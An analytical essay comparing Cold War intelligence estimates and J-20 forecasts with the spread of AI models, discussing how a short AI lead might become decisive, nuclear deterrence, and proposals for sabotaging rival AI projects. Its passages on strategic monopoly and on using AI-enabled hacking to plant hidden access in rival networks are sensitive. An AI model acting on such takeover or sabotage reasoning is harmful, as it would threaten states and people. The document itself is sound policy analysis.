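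### How the agencies arrived at 140 to 200 missiles

The February 1960 estimate, U.S. intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, rested mainly on a judgment about what the Soviets wanted. The analysts asked how many missiles Moscow would need to cripple the American bomber bases before the bombers could take off. The answer depends heavily on how often a missile works. If each one works with probability r, the chance that at least one of n missiles aimed at a base works is

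1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Agencies at the time put Soviet missile reliability at 40–65%. For a 90% chance of at least one working missile per base, an attacker would need to assign five missiles to each base at 40% reliability, but only three at 65%. Attacking a hypothetical 100 bases would therefore take 500 missiles at the lower estimate and 300 at the higher. The real calculation also had to account for missile accuracy and the number of bases the United States would have by then.

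The agencies calculated that the Soviets would need 400–500 missiles on launchers to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Most of the agencies doubted that Moscow would try, since some American forces would survive and retaliate. They settled on 140–200 as enough for a strong deterrent. The Air Force objected that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building, reaching 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964, but its figure, like the others, did not come from counting missiles.

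By August 1960, the U.S. intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* conceded that the results of such calculations varied too much to be a reliable basis for estimating Soviet goals. It also could not identify any operational launch sites away from the test range. The Army argued in a footnote that this absence was itself evidence, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army had the better argument, though six months earlier it had also put the Soviet force at about 140.

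In June 1961 the agencies still could not confirm a launch site, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). They had reasonably good evidence for two to four groups of sites, though the Army and Navy considered it tenuous. They estimated that 10 to 15 groups existed, to allow for those they had probably missed. A month earlier, the CIA had noted that a rigid reading of the evidence could lead to an estimate of fewer than 50 missiles.

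### The correction of September 1961

The U.S. intelligence community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the main estimate to 10–25 launchers. Censors have removed the lines that identify the new evidence, but the analysts dated their better coverage from mid-1960, when CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, came into use. The CIA says its analysis before the U-2 spy plane and CORONA was often based on fragmentary sources. Gresham writes in Warfare History Network that the estimate also used information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

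The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. They found five confirmed or possible groups of sites, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and found no missiles in many of the places they had suspected. The figure of 10–25 was still an estimate, and its upper end allowed for sites they had not found.

Their new explanation was that Moscow had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of its first ICBMs and wait for a better model, because the first worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely. The Soviets did later build a large force, with about 1,500 ICBM launchers by October 1972. The Air Force had expected around 1,450 by 1966, so it was more wrong about the pace than about the eventual scale.

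Estimates of shorter-range Soviet missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, were much more accurate. In August 1960 the agencies expected 250 launchers by mid-1961, and in September 1961 they put the number at 250–300. Their forecast was about right, although they had wrongly believed that the missiles were deployed in mobile units. They knew more about this programme because they had tracked about two test flights a month since 1955. Bombers were also easier to count. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA explained that its bomber figures came mainly from good information on production and units, while its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and Soviet military thinking.

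The services' interests probably account for some of their disagreement. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs and competed with the Army and Navy for money, so it had the most to gain from a high Soviet count. Gresham recounts that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted the new American missile force to match the Soviet one. The head of the Air Force's bomber and missile command was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, roughly ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The Air Force gave the highest figure in three of the four estimates, and in the fourth, from February 1960, its figure was near the top of the range.

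The Air Force's interest in buying missiles can explain why its estimates stayed above the others, but not why every agency began with a figure several times too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate was nearly as far off in August 1960, and the Army and Navy estimates had been too high in February. The shared error had more to do with the lack of observation and the method all the agencies used to make up for it.

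### China's J-20 fighter

The J-20 is China's first stealth fighter, an aircraft that radar has difficulty detecting. In 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was defending a decision to stop buying the American F-22 after 187 aircraft, and part of his case was that China was far behind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn’t Get the Memo* quotes his statements from that spring, Inside Defense his speech in July, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Reasonably Good Shape* the revised forecast he gave the Senate in 2011:

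| Source of figure | Chinese stealth fighters by 2020 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, June 2009 | None | "a few hundred" |
| Gates, July 2009 | None | "a handful" |
| Gates, February 2011 | Perhaps 50 | "maybe a couple of hundred" |
| Later outside estimates | About 50 built by the end of 2019 | About 300 in service in late 2025 |

In April 2009, Gates cited intelligence implying that China's J-20 fighter would enter service in 2020. It entered service in late 2016, according to *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026). The predicted date was therefore about four years too late, much like the one for the Soviet bomb.

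The revised forecast, made a few weeks after the aircraft's first flight, was much better. It was about right for 2020 and about a third too low for 2025. Gates still expected the Chinese and Russians to "run into a number of the same challenges we did" with stealth, again using the American experience as the model. In mid-2009 he had defended the same decision with two forecasts for 2025 that differed by a factor of ten or more. The June figure proved to be good, but the other, "a handful", was badly wrong.

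J-20s are still difficult to count, even though they fly in public and carry serial numbers. Around the end of 2022, one count gave at least 200 and another at least 150. The aviation writer Andreas Rupprecht believes China had received about 500 by mid-2026. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of 300 in late 2025 and production of about 120 a year, unless many finished aircraft were still waiting for delivery or one of the figures is wrong.

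### Scoring long-range forecasts

Famous failures are a biased sample because people rarely remember the forecasts that came true. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took a more systematic approach, searching for 1990s works that described warfare in 2020. They extracted 81 specific predictions about land warfare from five authors or groups. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

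Ten senior US Army scientists then judged the predictions, and at least four of them rated each one. A prediction scored 1 if any technologically developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. Partly correct predictions earned partial credit. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

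The average score was 0.76. Predictions about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about physical systems, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain:

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
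| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

An older study they cite found the same pattern. It examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. The study's author suggested that computing had already shown a steady trend of rising performance and falling cost, which forecasters could extend.

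These scores are less encouraging for anyone tracking a rival. A prediction counted as correct if any country achieved it, so the study tested predictions of whether a technology would exist, not who would have it or how many they would build. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and left out predictions too vague to judge. They also did not look for important technologies that all five sources had missed, though they consider such omissions just as serious a failure. The experts judged the predictions about two years before 2020, so some that they judged wrong may since have come true.

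Measured accuracy depends heavily on how strictly timing is scored. In another study that Kott and Perconti cite, a forecast counted as correct only if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted one, so an event expected in ten years had to happen between seven and 13 years after the forecast. Only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead passed, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones. By that rule, the CIA's 1948 forecast of a Soviet bomb fails badly. The 2009 forecast for the J-20 is borderline, because an error of about four years is a smaller share of 11 years than of five.

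### What made estimates too low or too high

The bomb and J-20 forecasts were about when a rival would first succeed, while the missile forecasts were about how many missiles it would have. A follower needs only one success to end a monopoly, and the leader has already shown that it can be done. To build hundreds of missiles, a government has to keep choosing them over other things. Analysts in the 1940s had little doubt that Stalin wanted a bomb, but they misjudged how soon he could have one. In 1960 the agencies agreed that Soviet industry could build several hundred missiles and misjudged whether the government would choose to build that many.

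A forecast of when a Chinese developer will match an existing American model resembles the American forecast of the first Soviet bomb, and is likely to give too late a date, as that one did. If analysts infer from Beijing's stated ambitions how widely China's armed forces will use AI by some date, they may overestimate it, as American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap."

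American analysts made errors in both directions by using their own country as the model for the Soviet Union. They relied on the American timetable and expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. In 1960 American planners worried most about losing their bomber bases, so analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy those bases. The resulting estimate was too high because Moscow gave priority to missiles aimed at Europe.

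The analysts underestimated the pace of the Soviet bomb program even though they tried to be cautious. The State Department noted in July 1949 that military planners used the bomb estimates and put "a premium on being safe", so the analysts had assumed reasonably quick Soviet progress. The earliest date they allowed was still ten months too late. Their assumption of quick progress did little to offset their errors about Soviet raw materials and reactor type.

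Successive estimates can agree and still be wrong. *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (March 1957), an official review of earlier missile forecasts, noted that a match between a new estimate and an old one does not establish that the old one was right. In 1948 and 1949, the CIA repeatedly gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, using largely the same assumptions about uranium each time. Similarly, if several estimates that put China six months behind in AI rely on the same benchmarks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

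Direct observation corrected the estimates in every case, but in 1949 it came only after the Soviet atomic test. Satellites can give some warning by detecting launch sites under construction. But observation is better at establishing what a rival has than what it will do. In September 1961, with the best evidence they had ever had, the agencies declined to estimate the number of Soviet ICBMs beyond mid-1963, partly because they thought Soviet leaders had quite possibly not yet decided how many to build.

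## Speed and decisiveness: software compared with physical weapons

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, whereas Z.ai took about four months to come close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at writing attack code. Software spreads faster than the bomb did, but matching a rival's best model is only one step towards using one in a conflict. Armed forces still have to get the system in quantity, connect it to their existing equipment and train people to use it, which gives the other side time to respond.

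### From first demonstration to countermeasures

The times below come from different systems and different decades, so they give only a rough idea of the difference:

| Stage | AI models | Physical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about 6 weeks before outsiders heard of it | An American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test within 5 days |
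| Copying by a rival | 7 months on average for Chinese models | 49 months for the atomic bomb, about 11 years for a stealth fighter (from the American F-22 to the J-20) |
| Production | Hours to copy the files, but months or years to get chips to run many copies | 3 years from entry into service to about 50 J-20s, 9 years to about 300 |
| Fielding | The same day for anyone who downloads an open-weight model, 18 months for GPT-4 in a top-secret government cloud | 11 years on average for major American weapons, counted from the start of the programme |
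| Training of users | 9 years from the start of Project Maven to an order making it a permanent programme | More than 20 years from the first aircraft carrier to the carrier battles of the Second World War |
| Countermeasures | A month after Mythos Preview's launch, developers had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws it had found | 16 years from the American withdrawal from a missile-defence treaty to Russia's unveiling of a nuclear torpedo that avoids such defences |

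The 11-year average comes from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that 43 major weapon programmes had taken an average of 132 months to reach initial capability, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 programmes had not yet reached that point and expected to take 149 months.

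Both averages are probably too low. Fifteen more programmes had either no date to report or a secret one, and a programme that the Pentagon cancels early is left out of the first average. The Army spent more than seven years on the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, before giving up on it. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. OCX depends heavily on software, so software can take as long to deliver as a ship if a government buys it the same way.

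GAO's 11 years is the time needed to develop a new weapon, while the seven months by which Chinese models trail is the gap between two developers, so comparing them would be misleading. The six months that Moonshot usually takes between major releases is a closer equivalent to GAO's figure, which is still 22 times as long. But each Moonshot model improves on the one before, whereas some weapon programmes start almost from nothing. Peacetime procurement also explains part of the delay, since the United States went from its first small reactor to a bomb in 31 months during the Second World War.

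Outsiders can observe physical weapons at most of these stages. Satellites photographed Soviet launch sites while crews were still building them, and aviation writers count J-20s partly by their serial numbers. Factories and training exercises are hard to hide for years. An AI model goes through the same stages mostly as a file, so outsiders have less to observe. It is first demonstrated on the developer's own computers. If a rival copies it by distillation, the traces are mainly in the request records of the company whose model is being copied. Satellites can't detect someone making another thousand copies, and a military unit that starts using the model looks much as it did before.

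Data centres are easier to see. Epoch AI could estimate the power supply and chips of Huawei's site at Horinger, for example. But analysts can't tell from a photograph of a data centre whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. They can often see a new aircraft years before it matters in a war, but they usually learn most about a new AI model on the day of its release, when it is already in use.

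### Why a fast model does not mean a fast military

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a theory of which armed forces benefit from a new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. Cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Change is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main job, or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

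Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it had the world's best battleships and at first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for them. Britain lost its early advantage because the Japanese and American navies reorganised around carriers and used them as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

On this theory, commercial AI should spread quickly among armed forces and give nobody a long lead, because businesses pay for the research and much of it has both civilian and military uses. AI developed only through defence research would be harder to imitate, so its inventor would stay ahead for longer. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, such as image recognition, and models have since become far more general. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz applies much the same reasoning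 to AI as a general-purpose technology. *Engines of power*, a study of electricity and AI, likewise concludes that general-purpose technologies affect many parts of a military, but slowly. It predicts that they will favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industry in the same technology.

Project Maven shows how long it can take a military to adopt AI software. The Pentagon founded it in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first largely to analyse drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees, and the data company Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system combines intelligence from many sources on one digital map and helps commanders find and strike targets. By March 2026 every regional command used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).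 That month the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme with stable funding by the end of September, DefenseScoop (2026) reports.

Adoption was much faster near the end of those nine years. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reported about 20,000 users, up from roughly 5,000 a year earlier. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading into logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Yet 20,000 users is a small share of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty. The slow start was also partly due to the technology, since the AI of 2017 could do far less. A force that already has Maven can probably adopt the next model faster than it adopted Maven.

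A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 makes it a main purchasing criterion that suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the source for the 18 months for GPT-4 in the table, calls the new rule a sharp break with the past. But 30 days is a target, and installing a model doesn't mean that anyone uses it. A new model is also of limited use to officers if it can't find or read their data. In the same strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, ordered its branches to deliver catalogues of their data, which a memorandum had already required in May 2021.

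Older hardware programmes give even less reason to expect speed. The Army has tried for eight years to equip soldiers with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. According to GAO, none of its three efforts has produced an operational system.

The best models may also be unsuitable for the front line. The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or sensors, and that an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a reliable connection, but the project was still at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations.

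A country's armed forces may not have access to the country's best model. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, with a $200 million contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. An outside analyst who assumed that American forces were as far ahead as American laboratories would have missed this gap.

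Public evidence about China is much thinner. The Cipher Brief describes a centralised system that can direct civilian AI companies towards military work, and reports that DeepSeek's models are helping to modernise military healthcare. Such a system might adopt AI faster, but no Chinese equivalent of GAO publishes how long its programmes take. Estes argues that once models are good enough, speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality. If that is right, China could trail by six months in models and still lead in military use, or the United States could have a larger lead in military use than in models.

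### Drones and hacking as middle cases

Drones are built in factories, but much of their improvement can come from software, which a manufacturer can update in a day. Many drones are also cheap, so by Horowitz's theory money is a minor obstacle and adoption depends on whether a force will change how it fights. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon discusses drones, whose early use helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back the Russian army. Neither country leads the world in AI, and in both cases adopting the technology quickly mattered more than having invented it.

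Drones are harder to monitor than most physical weapons because they can be small enough to hide in ordinary cargo. Satellites that can find a missile base are little help in finding drones inside a lorry. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them in a large attack on airfields there.

Hacking is closer to pure software. An attacker can copy a working tool at once, and an AI model can run many attempts in parallel. But each attack also requires access to a particular network, which may take months to gain, and a patch can make the tool useless. A country that leads in hacking therefore has to keep finding new flaws, whereas one that leads in tanks still has the tanks a year later. AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag suggests how soon others can look for the same flaws.

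### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The answer depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far behind the nearest rival is. If the transition takes less time than the rival's lag, the leader completes it before the rival starts. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites Bostrom's fast case, which takes "minutes, hours, or days". At that speed, a six-month lead would be more than enough. But if the transition takes 18 months, as in Gan's model of a pause, a rival six months behind starts when the leader is a third of the way through.

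The reason to expect a fast climb is automated research, the feedback loop that drives *AI 2027*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), a safety researcher and two technology executives, suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. If only the leader has the faster tools, the same six months cover very different distances:

| Leader's speed compared with the old pace | Progress in six months, at the old pace | Where the speed comes from |
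|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 6 months | No speed-up |
| 1.9 times | 11 months | METR's measurement of Anthropic's index scores |
| 3 times | 18 months | The top of METR's overall range for Anthropic |
| 10 times | 5 years | An assumption about fully automated research |

The measured speed-ups are large, but they turn a six-month lead into only about a year. The case for a decisive advantage depends on the speed in the last row or a faster one, which nobody has observed. METR's result makes it more plausible that AI can accelerate AI research at all. It doesn't show that research will keep getting faster, since a shortage of chips for experiments could slow it down.

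Hendrycks and colleagues then say that a state with such a lead could develop cyber weapons that disable a rival's infrastructure, much better missile defences, or sensors that make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where missile submarines are. They call sole control of such technology a strategic monopoly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists world domination as the first step of their argument, and the other steps matter much less if that one fails.

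The atomic bomb is an imperfect historical test. The United States had a monopoly on it for four years but could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and was unwilling to start another war. Superintelligence might give its owner more options than a small stock of bombs did, but the owner would still need to be willing to use them before losing its lead.

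### Nuclear forces as a limit

Fearon argues that no plausible lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's country. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, an AI boom that made one country vastly richer would not let it capture a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

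To escape this, a country would need either to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them in flight. A surviving force that can hit back is called a *second-strike* force. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, missiles and bombers so that no single attack can destroy them all. An attacker would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly on the same day, without ever having rehearsed against the real target. Greater intelligence would help with planning, but it couldn't replace the results of such a rehearsal.

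The defender can also make the problem harder, often at lower cost. It can use decoys, move launchers at random, or disconnect command systems from outside networks. Even a superintelligent opponent cannot predict which route a general will take if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private. If missile defence became almost perfect, a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy city or deliver it by sea. Russia's Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo in the table, is partly a response to American missile defence.

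Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts this is possible. Nuclear threats are believable only over interests a country cares about intensely, so they protect a disputed island less than a capital. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons of their own. A large AI lead could therefore change the world a great deal without letting the United States or China conquer the other.

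Better AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't make a first strike safe. If a government fears that its submarines have become easier to find, it may build more weapons or put them on higher alert. During a crisis, each side might then worry that the other will strike first. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in this mutual fear.

### What six months would change

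A six-month lead has its clearest effect in hacking. If only one country had a model like Mythos Preview, it could spend several months searching its rivals' networks for flaws and leaving hidden access behind. Some of that access might remain after the rivals caught up.

Whether this would be decisive is much less certain. Fearon points out that disabling an enemy's communications usually works only temporarily, so the attacker must follow up with physical force before the effect wears off. The same AI can also help defenders find the flaws first. If both sides have it, commanders may trust their own systems less, and so could be more reluctant to start a complicated operation. The danger is greatest when one country has a lead that lets it repair its own networks while disabling its opponent's. A six-month lead might be enough for that in some systems, but AISI's tests on undefended networks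 can't settle the question.

Finding missile submarines is a harder test for those who believe in a decisive lead. Public AI benchmarks don't measure this skill, so both sides rely on arguments about physics and engineering. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same chance p of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all eight is

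p⁸

If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each of the eight boats, its chance of destroying all eight is 0.4%. At 90% per boat, the chance rises to 43%. To be 90% sure of destroying all eight, the attacker would need about a 98.7% chance against each. The outcomes might not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensors could reveal every boat. That would help the attacker, but the chance of destroying all eight can never exceed the chance of destroying any given boat. A single surviving boat could still retaliate against several cities.

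Six months is also very short compared with the time needed to build ships and sensors for the search, so a sudden lead could help mainly by getting more out of existing sensors. If it did, the victim might be vulnerable for years, because many remedies are physical. The first of the new American Columbia-class missile submarines is already at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, according to GAO. Fearon passes on a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. The lake has no outlet to the sea, so China would have to build or assemble them there. Decoys and changes to patrol routes would be quicker. A short lead in software could therefore open a long period of vulnerability, but only if it makes submarines far easier to find than anyone has shown it can.

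For drones, the result depends on factories. Suppose AI gives the leader a much better design, and the follower copies it six months later. Each side needs four months to prepare its factories, after which the leader makes 100,000 drones a month and the follower 300,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how production can outweigh a lead:

| Months after the leader has the design | Leader's drones | Follower's drones |
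|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 600,000 | 0 |
| 13 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 16 | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 |

The leader has an advantage for nine months, which could matter if a war over Taiwan broke out during that time. After month 13 the follower has more. If the improvement is only in software, both sides can add it to drones they already have, so the leader gains its advantage sooner and the follower can remove it without building new factories. Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. He adds that AI's greatest military effect may be to make one country's weapons industry far more efficient than others'. That advantage would last longer than one from a good design, but would take longer to achieve.

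Fast copying weakens the argument for a decisive lead in all three cases, though not equally. Secrecy slows copying, so hidden models are the most plausible route to a decisive lead and the hardest for rivals to detect.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country control of superintelligence. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a dangerous project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating afterward.

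A state could begin by spying on the project and secretly disrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack power stations or data centres with cyber weapons, and finally missiles. To keep this from turning into a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which actions count as serious escalation, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to verify what rivals are doing. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance.

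That prediction about how states behave may well be right, but whether the result would be stable is a separate question. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, when everyone knows it has happened. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge correctly how close the rival is. *AI Frontiers* gives several reasons to doubt that it could. Governments can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. Progress may come in bursts, and it may be spread over many companies and sites. Spying on a rival closely enough to monitor its progress also looks like an attempt to steal its work.

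Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many American developers, said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. R1 did not threaten anyone's survival, and Amodei later argued that it was in line with existing trends. If a model that fit the trend surprised American agencies, they could easily miss one that departed from it.

A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed warning. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to achieve a decisive lead. An intelligence agency would notice 80% of the time if it were true, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is real is then

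(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

Seven in ten of this hypothetical agency's alarms would be false, even though it is quite good at its job. A government that bombed a data centre after every alarm would usually attack a country that was not about to win, but if it waited for better evidence, it might wait too long. *AI Frontiers* warns that each side could then feel pressure to attack first because it expects the other to.

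American companies have had weak security, so China can spy on them more easily than foreign agencies can penetrate Chinese laboratories. But many Chinese developers publish their models, which Americans can test. A state could also spread false information to look less advanced than it is, which would undermine an agreement much as hidden progress does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Sabotage could fail even if the warning was correct. Destroying a data centre could delay a rival for a long time, because chips and power equipment are slow to replace. But the model is a file, and its developer may keep copies elsewhere, so an attack on buildings is more useful before training finishes than after it. The attacker would also be striking the territory of a nuclear power. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the theory into three claims and examines the grounds for each.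 Separating them is useful because a government could accept that superintelligence is dangerous without accepting that attacks would prevent it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government might attack because it thinks a rival is close to a decisive lead, even if the lead would not have been decisive. So even if Fearon is right about submarines, leaders who don't believe him might still start a war. To prevent such attacks, Mueller suggests making them less likely to succeed, threatening retaliation, or offering rivals benefits for holding back. Retaliation is difficult when an attack is secret, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

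The contributors disagree about whether a faster race to advanced AI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open one could be, because the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before advanced AI arrives. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing is itself dangerous because it makes developers careless about safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a country that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

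Other proposals try to make a lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A rival would gain less from attacking an industry that could recover. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. An earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), examined the sabotage proposal soon after it appeared, and *AI Frontiers* credits it with identifying further weaknesses.

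In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why ordinary arms control would be difficult for AI. Inspectors can usually tell a missile from a civilian product, but military and civilian AI may run on the same chips and even use the same model. Inspecting a rival's AI would also expose its military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or verifiable markings. This would help an outside analyst more than another satellite would, but only if countries had reason to follow the rules when unobserved.

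Some researchers think the race has no finish line that would make sabotage worthwhile. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Another RAND analysis argues that countries or companies that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding its failures. Both arguments are about the future, as is the case for a decisive lead, but they fit Maven's nine years better than the theory that the country with the best model wins within months.
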